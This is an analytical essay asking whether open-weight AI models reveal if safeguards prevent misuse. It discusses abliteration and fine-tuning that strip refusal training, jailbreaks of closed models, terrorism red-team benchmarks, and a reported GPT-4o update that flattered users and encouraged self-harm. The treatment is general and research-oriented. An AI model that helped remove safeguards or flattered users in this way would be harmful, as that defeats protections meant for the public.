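# Open-weight models as a natural experiment for whether safeguards prevent AI misuse

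## Open-weight models, safeguards and the idea of a natural experiment

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its trained parameters, so anyone with the hardware can run, alter and copy it. A closed model stays on machines its developer controls, and people can use it only through a service. Developers of both kinds usually add safeguards, measures meant to stop a model from helping with harm, but people who download an open-weight model can remove them. If safeguards are what keeps AI misuse low, misuse should be more common where they are missing, and the spread of open-weight models should make the difference visible.

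### Weights and who holds them

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a comparatively short program that uses them to turn a request into a reply. Training sets the numbers, and nearly everything the model can do depends on them, so a developer who publishes the weights gives others the working model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, notes that most models popularly called "open source" are only open-weight, because the release leaves out the training data and pipeline.

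A closed model runs on the provider's machines, so the provider can log requests and replies, ask customers who they are, look for signs of abuse and close accounts. When someone runs an open-weight model on their own computer, the developer cannot monitor that use or trace a harmful act back to its source, as Tse and colleagues point out. A closed provider can also watermark whatever its service produces, but a person with a local copy can leave the watermark out. Small models run on ordinary devices, but the largest need substantial computing power and expertise to run or retrain, and for those Tse and colleagues expect the danger to come mainly from well-resourced attackers.

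Open-weight and closed models also differ in what a developer can do after a mistake. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two releases by OpenAI. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from the same year with more than three million downloads a month, because downloaded copies would keep working even if OpenAI stopped offering the file.

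### Which safeguards survive publication

Refusal training teaches the model itself to decline harmful requests. It changes the model's weights, so every downloaded copy includes its effect. An open-weight model may well refuse when someone downloads it and asks for something dangerous.

Service-side safeguards operate outside the model and include filters that scan requests and replies, account monitoring, identity checks and bans. They apply only while a provider runs the model. A developer can publish a filter alongside the weights, which Casper and colleagues think is worth doing, but anyone running the model can easily switch the filter off. A company that hosts an open-weight model for customers can add its own filters and logs, so knowing that someone used an open-weight model is not enough to determine how guarded their access was.

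Once a model's weights are published, other people can remove its refusal training without the developer's cooperation. One way is fine-tuning, which means training the model further on selected data. Another is abliteration, which means altering the weights directly to suppress the tendency to refuse. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) quote an earlier finding that helps explain why removal works. It found that fine-tuning rarely changes a model's underlying abilities and typically adds a thin "wrapper" over them. Refusal training is itself a kind of fine-tuning, and the knowledge it hides remains in the model and can be recovered.

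Removing a model's safeguards produces an uncensored model, one that seldom or never refuses. Most users don't have to do this themselves. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel, reports that copies with the safeguards deliberately removed are freely available on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. One person's alteration therefore serves everyone who downloads it. OpenAI anticipated this with gpt-oss. Before the release, it fine-tuned the model to perform malicious tasks, to learn how dangerous a hostile version could become, and concluded that it posed no greater danger than models already available. Altered versions appeared after the release, and OpenAI cannot recall them or the original. People can also weaken a model's refusals by accident when they fine-tune it on harmless data.

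Researchers have looked for safeguards that keep working after a model's weights are published. O'Brien and colleagues filtered dangerous material out of the training data, reasoning that nobody can uncover knowledge a model never acquired. Casper and colleagues consider the evidence for filtering fairly good when it targets whole fields of science, but poor when it targets niche topics or habits such as toxic language. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) disputes even the favorable evidence, arguing that the resistance to tampering O'Brien and colleagues measured comes from how they represented the model's parameters and may have little to do with the filtering. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, an expert assessment led from the UK, called protections for open-weight models immature.

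Users can also bypass the safeguards on closed models with jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get a guarded model to comply. Some providers also sell fine-tuning, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) recounts an experiment that compromised the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, for less than $0.20. Unlike the publisher of an open-weight model, a provider can monitor what its customers train and withdraw the feature.

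### The attacks that have not come

Much of the worry about missing safeguards is that a model might help a small group kill many people, either by making a biological or chemical weapon or by crippling systems on which many lives depend. AI developers and the risk-assessment teams of government institutes now treat such an attack as a credible concern, according to the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October 2026. No mass-casualty attack that AI made possible is on record, and the paper offers nine falsifiable predictions about how the first one will occur.

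That statement is narrower than it may sound, because terrorists do use AI. A Cambridge study of the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram draws on 57 interviews with 27 former members (Mohammed, 2026, *Boko Haram used ChatGPT, other AI tools to plan attacks, build bombs*). Former fighters described getting help with bomb-making, planning and propaganda from both American and Chinese chatbots (Chow, 2026, *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks*). These accounts are recollections, and Boko Haram was killing people long before it had chatbots, but they do show that AI has played some part in terrorism. There are four competing explanations for why the catastrophe that so many people feared has not happened.

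The safeguards may work. ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026) reported that in September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the closed Claude models, said it had blocked malicious uses, including research that could have led to biological weapons. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reported that the people blocked on those grounds were scientists. So service-side safeguards do catch some people whose work alarms the provider. But we can't tell from a block whether the work would have ended in a weapon, and Anthropic can count only the attempts it noticed. There is also evidence that the safeguards are weak. According to Juelich's *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (2026), the US Government Accountability Office reported on November 18, 2026 that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, all closed services with safeguards, had produced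 viable plans for terrorist attacks when its investigators prompted them.

Alternatively, the models may have been too weak for the safeguards to have much to prevent. *Will generative AI fundamentally change terrorist threats*, an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at the US military academy at West Point, found that AI speeds up propaganda and research on targets, but found limited evidence that it significantly improves terrorists' ability to carry out attacks. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, likewise predicts an effect that is "cumulative rather than revolutionary". This explanation fits past years better than it will fit future ones. Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, points to recent work in which scientists used AI to produce novel viruses.

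The obstacles may lie elsewhere. A would-be attacker with perfect instructions still has to want to attack, obtain materials, make the weapon, deliver it and avoid arrest. Al-Qaeda invested heavily in chemical, biological and radiological weapons in the 1990s and early 2000s, but the same West Point article notes that it has yet to show a serious operational capability. Terrorists tend to prefer tools that are cheap, reliable and easy to get. The article gives the example of a Swiss parking timer that the Provisional IRA used in its bombs in the 1970s. Peter Bergen gives a similar history in the Combating Terrorism Center's *Terrorists and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2026), in which the great fear after the attacks of September 11, 2001 was followed only by crude experiments of low lethality. Bergen nevertheless thinks AI and synthetic biology will probably put pathogens within terrorists'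 reach. On that view, terrorists were held back partly by a lack of knowledge, which a capable model could help them overcome.

The remaining possibility is that the attack has not happened yet. Guerra writes that there is still time to build defences. Rare events can also be many years apart by chance. Suppose AI had raised the worldwide rate of such attacks to an average of one a decade, equally likely in any year. The probability of three years without one would still be about 74 per cent (e^−0.3). A few years without an attack are therefore weak evidence that the danger is small, whatever one thinks of safeguards.

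All four explanations can be partly true at once, and all of them predict that no attacks will be recorded, so the absence of attacks cannot show how much each one contributes. Telling them apart requires a comparison in which the safeguards differ and other conditions are much the same.

### Natural experiments

The most reliable way to make such a comparison is to assign people to the two conditions at random, but nobody will give models without safeguards to randomly chosen would-be attackers. A natural experiment instead compares groups that circumstances, rather than researchers, exposed to different conditions.

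John Snow, a London physician who believed that cholera spread through drinking water, studied the classic natural experiment in 1854. In a large part of south London, two water companies had laid pipes down the same streets. The Southwark and Vauxhall Company took its water from the Thames at Battersea, where the river carried the city's sewage. The Lambeth Company had supplied equally foul water during the epidemic of 1849, but had since moved its intake upriver to Thames Ditton, beyond the sewage, so next-door neighbours could now be drinking different water. Snow reckoned that some 300,000 people had been divided into two groups "without their choice, and, in most cases, without their knowledge". This was a slight exaggeration, since owners or occupiers had picked a supplier when the companies competed for customers. But cholera would hardly have influenced their choice, and the University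 of East Anglia's *Snow's "Grand Experiment"*, a modern teaching text, stresses that Snow saw no systematic difference between the two sets of customers.

Snow then traced the water supply of the houses where people had died, with a medical colleague covering some of the districts. Many residents could not name their water company, so Snow tested the water for salt. The Battersea supply contained about forty times as much as the Lambeth supply. Parliament had a count of the houses each company served. In the first seven weeks of the epidemic, 1,263 people died in the 40,046 houses supplied by the Southwark and Vauxhall Company and 98 in the 26,107 houses supplied by the Lambeth Company, or 315 deaths per 10,000 houses compared with 37. The ratio between the two death rates was more than eight to one in those weeks and about five to one in the next seven. The fall did not surprise Snow, because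 by then the disease was also reaching Lambeth customers by other routes.

Open-weight models seem to make a similar comparison possible. Developers, not researchers, decided which models would be open, for reasons of business and national policy that had little to do with measuring misuse. As a result, people can put much the same request to a model behind a guarded service or to an uncensored copy on their own machine. Petropoulos and colleagues call each new open-weight release "another uncontrolled experiment on the public", though they mean this as a criticism.

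The comparison with Snow's study is weakest on how people came to be in each group, which was the strongest part of his case. His households were divided by the accident of which pipe ran into the house, whereas users choose their models, and a person planning harm has an obvious reason to choose one that will not refuse or report. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that many users lack the skill or the incentive to remove safeguards, and that highly motivated malicious actors are the concern. If unguarded models are misused more, the cause may be that people planning harm sought them out, rather than the lack of safeguards. But convenience and the price of hardware also keep some attackers on the popular closed services; Boko Haram's fighters, for example, used ChatGPT.

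Access to AI also varies by degree, whereas the water was either clean or foul. It ranges from an uncensored copy to a well-monitored service, with jailbroken closed models and unmodified open-weight ones in between. The groups also affect each other. The same report warns that attackers may study an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones, so publishing one model can weaken another's safeguards. And the models differ in ability as well as in safeguards. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that the best open-weight models trail the closed frontier by 6 to 12 months, which is enough to distort a comparison if the newest models are the first able to help with something dangerous.

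Snow could also use a salt test to establish which company's water had gone into each house. Investigators have no equivalent test to show which AI model was used in a crime. A closed provider may hold logs that link an account to the crime, but a model on a private laptop may leave no trace outside it, so known cases will tend to involve closed models even if cases involving open models are just as common. Lastly, Snow had 1,361 deaths to divide between two companies in those first seven weeks. Neither open nor closed models have made a mass-casualty attack possible, so any numerical comparison has to start from lesser and more frequent harms.

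## What the comparison would have to show, and what can distort it

Asking whether safeguards matter can mean asking whether they change a model's answers, whether they lower a malicious user's chance of success, or whether they lower total harm when unguarded models are also available. These questions can have different answers. Suppose a closed model refuses to write messages for a fraudster posing as a bank. The safeguards have changed the model's answer, but if the fraudster rewords the request and gets the messages an hour later, the fraud is about as likely to succeed as before. If the fraudster downloads an uncensored model instead, the bank's customers may still lose money even though the closed model never wrote the messages.

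### From refusals to harm

Researchers can fairly easily test whether safeguards change answers by putting the same requests to a guarded and an unguarded model and counting the refusals. They still have to decide how much of the system to test. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024) treats safeguards as an attribute of a whole AI system, not of the model alone. Testing only the weights would miss any filter a hosting company has added, and a short test of a closed service would miss the ban that a persistent user eventually receives.

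To get from refusals to a malicious user's chance of success, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, propose a calculation based on time. Their would-be attacker is a novice with less than $30,000 who spends more than two weeks on the attempt. The expected harm in a year is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts, D is the expected damage from a success, p(t) is the chance of success for someone who spends time t, and f(t) describes how much time attackers are willing to spend. Safeguards enter the calculation as delay. An attacker who needs r requests and makes Q of them a day finishes in r/Q days with an unguarded model. Evading safeguards adds E(r) days. With 300 requests at ten a day and 60 days lost to evasion, for instance, the attacker has on day 90 the chance of success that an unguarded model would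 have given on day 30, and many attackers will have stopped by then.

A developer would estimate the delay by paying a red team to try to defeat the safeguards and recording how long it takes to get each harmful request answered. The developer would test account bans separately and add the delay they cause. Comparing the expected harm with and without the guarded assistant then gives the risk that the assistant adds. Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters and accept that some of its assumptions are false. For example, they hold the number of attempts fixed, which leaves out people whom safeguards discourage from trying.

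In one simulation, a new jailbreak suddenly defeats every safeguard. Because misuse attempts take time, the risk takes three months to exceed the developer's limit, and in that time the developer can repair the safeguards or restrict access. The publisher of an open-weight model can't do either for copies that people have already downloaded.

The calculation also helps separate one attacker's prospects from total harm. Its baseline is a world without the new assistant, but that world may already contain an uncensored open-weight model of similar ability. If so, p(t) is high before the developer releases the assistant, which then adds little risk whether its safeguards are good or bad.

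### What each explanation predicts

The four explanations for the absence of an AI-enabled mass-casualty attack make different predictions about guarded and unguarded models, and those predictions also depend on whether the two kinds of model are equally capable.

| Explanation | Models of equal ability | Unguarded model less able |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards work | More harm per malicious user on the unguarded model, if both are able enough to help | A smaller difference, or none, until the unguarded model catches up |
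| Models have been too weak | Little harm from either until both are able enough | Harm starts with the abler, guarded model, if its safeguards fail |
| The obstacles lie elsewhere | Little difference, and little change as models improve | Little difference |
| The attack has not happened yet | No particular difference; attacks appear with time | No particular difference; attacks appear with time |

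The timing of harm offers the best chance of telling whether safeguards have prevented attacks or models have just been too weak to help with them. If safeguards have prevented attacks, harm should follow the release of a capable open-weight model but not the earlier release of an equally capable closed one. If models have just been too weak, harm should begin after the first capable model is released, which so far has usually been a closed one. Safeguards have nothing to withhold when a model is too weak to help, so finding no difference between weak open and closed models is not evidence about how strong ones would compare.

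A capability-matched comparison allows for the lag between open-weight and closed models by pairing an open-weight model with an older closed model of equal capability. The months between the two models can distort the comparison, because in that time defenders may have repaired their systems, criminals may have become better at using AI, and running a model may have become cheaper. Researchers also need to match the models on the harmful task itself, because two models with the same general test score can differ a good deal in how well they find flaws in software.

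Studying lesser crimes avoids part of this difficulty. Models have been able to write convincing fraudulent emails for years, so a lack of capability cannot explain a low rate of AI-written fraud. But a result for fraud may not apply to weapons, where an attacker also has to obtain materials and make something that works.

### An example with invented numbers

The choice of what to count can change the answer even when every figure is exact. The figures in the following example are invented.

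| | Open-weight models | Closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 million | 1 billion |
| Share of users who are malicious | 1% | 0.01% |
| Malicious users | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Share of malicious users who succeed | 10% | 2% |
| Incidents | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Incidents per million users | 1,000 | 2 |
| Share of incidents that investigators trace to a model | 5% | 50% |
| Incidents on record | 50 | 1,000 |

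Closed models are involved in twice as many incidents as open-weight models because so many more people use them. Open-weight models are involved in 500 times as many incidents per user, but only five times as many per malicious user. The remaining factor of 100 comes from self-selection, since malicious people make up 1 per cent of open-weight users and 0.01 per cent of closed-model users. Treating the 500-fold difference as the effect of safeguards would therefore exaggerate that effect by a factor of 100.

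Even the fivefold difference need not come from safeguards. Suppose there are two kinds of malicious user: committed users, who succeed 21 per cent of the time, and casual users, who succeed 1 per cent of the time, whether or not the model has safeguards. If committed users make up 45 per cent of the malicious users on open-weight models but only 5 per cent of those on closed models, the overall success rates are 10 per cent and 2 per cent. These match the rates in the table, even though safeguards have no effect on either kind of user's success. To rule this out, researchers would have to compare people of similar skill and determination, or observe what happens to the same people when their access changes.

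The comparison also has to account for how many attackers would have succeeded without AI. If one in a hundred would have, the unguarded models raised the success rate by 9 percentage points, to 10%, and the guarded models raised it by 1 point, to 2%. The unguarded models then added nine times as much to the success rate as the guarded ones did, although the success rate with them was five times as high.

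If investigators trace only a twentieth of the incidents involving open-weight models but half of those involving closed ones, the public record shows 50 open-weight incidents and 1,000 closed ones. Divided by the number of malicious users, that is 0.5 per cent for open-weight models and 1 per cent for closed ones, so closed models appear twice as dangerous as open-weight ones when they are really a fifth as dangerous. The apparent ratio is the true ratio multiplied by the ratio of the two detection rates, here 5 × 0.1 = 0.5. The order reverses in this example whenever investigators are more than five times as likely to trace an incident to a closed model as to an open-weight one. Real investigators do have trouble with attribution, so a long list of crimes committed with closed models is poor evidence that safeguards fail.

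### Two groups with no catastrophes

For the worst disasters, there may be no incidents to trace. Suppose we expect an average of 0.1 catastrophes from guarded models and 0.5 from unguarded ones over some period. If such events are independent, the probability of seeing none is e^−λ, where λ is the expected number. This is 90 per cent for the guarded models and 61 per cent for the unguarded ones. The probability that neither group produces a catastrophe is therefore 55 per cent, even though the unguarded models are five times as dangerous.

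Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write in *Beyond the Binary* that the lack of widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models "should not be mistaken for evidence of safety". It is evidence of safety, but weak evidence. Someone who thinks unguarded models are equally likely to cause an expected 0.1 or 0.5 catastrophes per period should, after one period without a catastrophe, put the odds at about 60 to 40 in favour of the lower figure. If the higher figure is right, it would take six such periods to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one catastrophe. More frequent harms are more informative, because chance would rarely hide a fivefold difference between expected counts of 10 and 50.

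### When a blocked user goes elsewhere

A successful block doesn't prevent harm if the attacker then gets the same help from another model. The effect of this substitution is simple to work out. Suppose that without safeguards on a closed model attackers would make N attempts, each causing an average harm h. The safeguards block a share b of the attempts. A share s of the blocked attackers switch to a substitute, which is e times as effective as the closed model would have been. The remaining harm has two parts:

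(1 − b)Nh, from attempts that the safeguards miss, and

b × s × e × Nh, from attackers who switch.

Subtracting both from the original Nh, and dividing by Nh, gives the share of harm that the safeguards prevent:

b(1 − s × e)

If a closed model's safeguards block 80 per cent of attempts, and half the blocked attackers switch to a substitute that is 60 per cent as effective, the safeguards prevent 56 per cent of the harm. If the substitute is as effective as the closed model, they prevent 40 per cent. If it is as effective and every blocked attacker switches to it, the safeguards prevent none of the harm, whatever share of attempts they block.

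When an open-weight model catches up with closed ones, e rises, so a closed model's safeguards can lose some of their value even if nobody weakens them. The product s × e can even exceed 1, because an attacker who leaves a service that would have reported them and continues unobserved on a private machine may do more damage than if the service had let them continue.

The formula gives all attackers equal weight, but the most dangerous ones are probably the most ready to switch. Suppose half the blocked attackers switch, but that half would have caused 90 per cent of the harm. Then s should be 0.9 instead of 0.5, and with b at 0.8 and e at 0.6, the share of harm prevented falls from 56 to 37 per cent.

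Substitution also distorts a direct comparison of the two groups of users. Suppose 1,000 equally dangerous attackers are split evenly between a closed model and an equally able open-weight one. The closed provider then introduces perfect safeguards, and its 500 attackers all move to the open-weight model. Every incident now involves the unguarded model, so the comparison would seem to show overwhelmingly that safeguards work, even though total harm has not changed. Laboratory tests mainly help estimate b, and measurements of models' abilities mainly help estimate e. Estimating s requires observing what people do when a model refuses.

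### Do blocked offenders switch?

When blocked offenders move to another place, target or method, criminologists call it displacement. They used to assume that displacement would largely cancel the benefit of blocking. Some of the best evidence against that assumption comes from research on suicide. The gas supplied to British homes once contained carbon monoxide, and in 1963 this gas accounted for 40 per cent of suicides in England and Wales. Suppliers then gradually removed the carbon monoxide. *The British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications* (Clarke and Mayhew, 1988) reports that annual suicides fell from 5,714 in 1963 to 3,693 in 1975, while they were rising in most other European countries.

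Forty per cent of 5,714 is about 2,290 deaths from gas, and the annual total of suicides fell by 2,021. If nothing else had affected the total, about 88 per cent of the gas deaths were not replaced by suicides by other means, which would put s × e at only 0.12. But other things did change, including unemployment, which rose between 1962 and 1971. In *Suicide, unemployment, and domestic gas detoxification in Britain*, Kreitman and Platt found a correlation of 0.88 between unemployment and suicides by other means from 1955 to 1980. Some of those suicides may therefore have come from worsening conditions rather than switching, although Kreitman and Platt thought the link with unemployment was complex and probably indirect.

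Some people did switch methods. *Method availability and the prevention of suicide* (Gunnell, Middleton and Frankel, 2000) found that a rise in deaths from drug overdose partly offset the fall among women and younger men. Among older men, overdoses rose only slightly, and suicide by every other method fell. A single national value of s doesn't show these differences by age and sex.

Other countries have had results like Britain's, but not consistently. *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates* (Lim, Buckley and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 62 studies from 26 countries and plotted the change in suicides by the restricted poison against the change in suicides by other methods. Full substitution would give a slope of −1, and the review found a slope of −0.06 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.25 to 0.14). Yet after carbon monoxide was removed from domestic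 gas, total suicide rates rose by 12 per cent in West Germany, 31 per cent in the Netherlands and 34 per cent in Belgium.

Those increases could reflect displacement, or a rising trend that hid the benefit of safer gas. Clark and Mayhew (1989), in *Crime as Opportunity*, considered both explanations for Scotland and the Netherlands. The Dutch figures in the later review point towards a rising trend. Between 1962 and 1973, suicides by gas fell by 13.6 per million people, while suicides by other methods rose by about 34 per million. Even if everyone blocked by the change had switched methods, that would explain less than half of the rise. In a study of AI misuse, general growth in AI crime after a provider tightened its safeguards could likewise be mistaken for substitution.

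How far people switch also depends on how close the substitute is. *Suicide in Sri Lanka 1975–2012*, a study of police and hospital data, relates the net effect of a restriction to the lethality of the restricted method and its substitute, and to the strength of the person's intent. It found some movement to other methods after pesticide bans, but a marked fall in total suicides. Lim and colleagues cite a comparison that may fit AI better than gas does, because the alternative is nearly identical. After authorities put barriers on some bridges, deaths fell by 86 per cent at those sites and rose by 44 per cent at sites without barriers, for a net fall of 28 per cent.

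Many suicide attempts are impulsive, so they are a limited guide to the behaviour of someone who has planned a crime for months. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviews evaluations of situational crime prevention, which makes particular crimes harder or riskier without trying to change the people who commit them. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement*, evaluators checked for displacement 572 times across 102 studies. They found it in 26 per cent of the checks and the opposite, a fall in crime beyond the intended target, in 27 per cent. In the 13 studies where the reviewers could compare the amounts, any increase from crime moving nearby was generally smaller than the reduction at the original target.

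In *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits*, Clarke and Weisburd suggest that prevention can spread this way because offenders don't know how far the new risk extends and exaggerate how much less rewarding the crime has become. If the same holds for AI, publicity about bans and arrests might discourage some people from using even a model that nobody monitors.

Switching from one AI model to another most resembles what criminologists call tactical displacement, a change of method or tool. Evaluators had looked for it only 49 times and found it 11 times. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing warns that evaluators may miss some displacement because offenders can move to crimes that are harder to detect, such as internet fraud. Career criminals and people who offend for money are more likely to switch than opportunists, but offenders of all kinds tend to stay with methods they know. Most of these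 studies concern physical places, where an offender has to find and learn a new target. Someone who already uses chatbots may find it much easier to learn another one.

Online markets provide a closer parallel. "Booters" are websites that, for a few dollars a month, flood a victim's internet connection with traffic until it fails. In December 2022 the FBI seized the domains of the 48 largest, about half of those then operating, and a second wave of seizures followed in May 2023. In *Assessing the Aftermath*, Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) combined data on visits to the seized sites with several independent records of attacks. Over half the sites from the first wave returned, typically within a day, but they drew 80 to 90 per cent fewer visits than before. The first wave cut attacks worldwide by 20 to 40 per cent, but the volume recovered within about six weeks. The second wave had little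 visible effect.

Even the six-week fall may overstate the seizures' effect, because attacks often decline around Christmas. The two biggest booters, which claimed more than half of all attacks, survived both waves. Vu and colleagues suggest that new sites and other methods of attack met the remaining demand. In the formula, s × e was well below 1 at first and close to 1 six weeks later. A study of AI safeguards that measured harm only in the month after a crackdown would therefore probably overrate the safeguards.

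### Marginal risk

Substitution works in the other direction too. If unguarded models are already available, publishing one more may add little harm. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, built a framework around this added harm, the marginal risk of open-weight models over closed models and existing technology such as web search. They borrowed its structure from threat modelling in computer security. An analyst takes six steps:

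1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open-weight models.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters and criminal law.
4. Look for evidence that open-weight models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Consider how easily defenders could respond to the addition, perhaps with AI of their own.
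6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

A study that shows only that an open-weight model gives accurate information about a dangerous pathogen identifies a threat but does not establish the baseline risk. If the same information is on Wikipedia, the model has duplicated an existing risk. Kapoor and colleagues applied the six steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of them incomplete. They added that an incomplete study isn't necessarily flawed, but it cannot show an increase in risk by itself.

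Kapoor and colleagues also worked through two cases. They judged the marginal risk of open-weight models low for finding flaws in software, because attackers already had automated tools for this, defenders could use the same tools, and a closed provider would struggle to distinguish an attacker's search from a defender's. They judged the marginal risk considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Photo-editing software had long made such images possible, but people could now fine-tune an open-weight image generator to depict a particular person and pass the model to others who had no technical skill. The judgement about software flaws concerned the models of early 2024 and assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, so applying it to the models of 2026 would require fresh evidence.

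The result depends heavily on the baseline. Kapoor and colleagues allow comparisons with current conditions or with a hypothetical alternative, such as releasing the same model as a closed service, and warn against assuming that the closed service would be safe. OpenAI faced this choice before it released gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) compared the model with three open-weight rivals, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with a version of OpenAI's closed o3 model that did not refuse. The non-refusing version served as an upper limit on what an attacker might get from o3 by jailbreaking it or by splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking parts. That is a sensible upper limit, but using it as a baseline assumes that the closed model's safeguards stop no one. If they stop even some attackers, gpt-oss added more risk than a comparison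 with the non-refusing o3 would suggest.

Critics of marginal risk worry most that small increases will add up. If each of 20 successive releases raises the risk by 5 per cent over the one before, every developer can truthfully report a small increase, but the total risk ends up 2.65 times what it was. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls reliance on marginal risk a "slippery slope", especially for open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw. The essay *Marginal risk is BS* adds that a developer could pass any test of marginal risk by advancing in smaller steps, and that ten companies each adding 1 per cent a month would together add about 10 per cent. It also objects that other people's recklessness doesn't excuse one's own.

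A commenter on the essay gave an example about AI systems that might kill everyone. Suppose each of three developers has an 80 per cent chance of building such a system, and whichever system comes first has a 10 per cent chance of being safe. The probability of disaster is then 89.28 per cent. With two developers it would be 86.4 per cent, so the third adds less than three percentage points. The essay's author accepted that the original arithmetic had been too simple. Although the example isn't about misuse, similar reasoning applies. The first unguarded model able to help with a particular attack may add a great deal of risk, while a second of equal ability may add very little because it gives most attackers nothing new. This is a reason to examine the first release most closely, but it doesn't answer the objection about many small steps.

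The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) proposes keeping the comparison but setting a fixed limit on tolerable risk in advance, so that small increases cannot add up without anyone objecting. It notes that stronger defences could also keep marginal risk low as models improve. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still treats marginal risk as a useful approach, but cautions that the effect of a release depends on its context and is hard to estimate.

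Tse and colleagues report in 2026 that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing tools and closed models, and Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much risk open-weight models add. A comparison on the day of release is also not enough. Tse and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model whose stronger reasoning made misuse more practical if jailbreaks still worked on it. They recommend that developers decide in advance which changes should trigger a new evaluation.

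## Laboratory tests of guarded and unguarded models

In a laboratory, researchers can give the same request to different models and change nothing else. They choose the model, which removes self-selection, and they see every answer, which removes the problem of attribution. If safeguards made no difference under these conditions, there would be little point in looking for their effect on crime.

### A benchmark built around terrorism

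Tech Against Terrorism, a London non-profit that works to disrupt terrorist activity online, tested 23 open-weight models and four closed ones and published the results in *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* in July 2026. The testers listed about 150 ways to misuse AI for terrorism and covered 26 of them in this first run. They graded nearly 2,500 responses, about 90 per model.

Every prompt was a single question in English, with no jailbreak and no follow-up. The testers used three framings, in which the user stated a wish to cause harm, gave no purpose, or claimed to be a researcher. Two of the open-weight models were uncensored versions that third parties had made and posted for download. The testers ran the standard versions of the same models for comparison.

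About a third of the responses gave usable help, meaning more than an ordinary web search returns. To measure this, the testers had software run equivalent searches, gathered what a competent person could have found in a similar time, and graded how much further the responses went. Fifteen of the 27 models gave usable help in at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons.

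The models refused outright in 57 per cent of cases. In another 15 per cent they opened with a refusal but then supplied the content, so judging responses by their opening words alone would overstate how well the safeguards worked.

The two uncensored models complied with 89 and 100 per cent of requests. Across the whole sample, compliance rose from 17 to 42 per cent when the stated purpose changed from harm to research and the technical content stayed the same. If those averages include the two uncensored models, and every model received equal numbers of each kind of prompt, compliance among the other 25 rose from about 11 to about 38 per cent. The safeguards therefore made a large difference under both framings, but a smaller one for users willing to lie about their purpose, as most attackers presumably are.

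Tech Against Terrorism concluded that whether a model was open or closed did not separate the safer models from the less safe ones. The safest models were Anthropic's Claude, which is closed, and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi. The two uncensored models and two models from the French company Mistral ranked lowest.

This is roughly what one should expect, because single-question tests mostly measure refusal training, and an unmodified open-weight model can have refusal training as good as a closed model's. Openness matters because it lets someone modify a model so that it no longer refuses. A study that compared all open-weight models with all closed ones would miss this because it would group Falcon3 with the uncensored models.

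The benchmark tested only four closed models and two uncensored ones, too few to support general statements about either group. Each answer came from a single prompt, so the results are a lower bound on what a persistent user could get. A small model may give little usable help because its knowledge is limited rather than because its safeguards work. Adam Hadley, who directs the benchmark, also runs the organisation, which urges governments to treat uncensored models as a major national-security concern. The people who wrote and graded the test thus campaign on the issue, though their results may still be accurate.

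In a larger run in October 2026, three in five of more than 130 models failed, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*. A model failed if it gave even one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject, or if it scored below 90 out of 100. A model that refuses 99 per cent of mass-casualty requests would still have a 63 per cent chance of failing after 100 of them, if each refusal is independent of the others. Such a strict standard makes sense where one answer could be disastrous, but it makes the failure rate a poor guide to how a typical model responds to a typical request.

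The October run also tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, before and after someone stripped its safeguards. Anadolu Ajansı, a Turkish news agency, reports in *Güvenlik önlemleri kaldırılan 5 yapay zeka modelinden 3'ü terörle ilgili testleri geçemedi* that the model's score fell from 97 out of 100 to about 3.

### Modified and unmodified copies

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) tested a wider range of harms than the terrorism benchmark, using 20 modified models from Hugging Face and five unmodified ones. The 50 prompts covered fraud, disinformation, criminal instructions, bias and breaches of European and Chinese rules. Sokhansanj had an AI model draft the prompts, then revised them by hand. He avoided well-known sets of test prompts because people who uncensor models may have trained the models on them, which would make the models look more compliant than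 they are.

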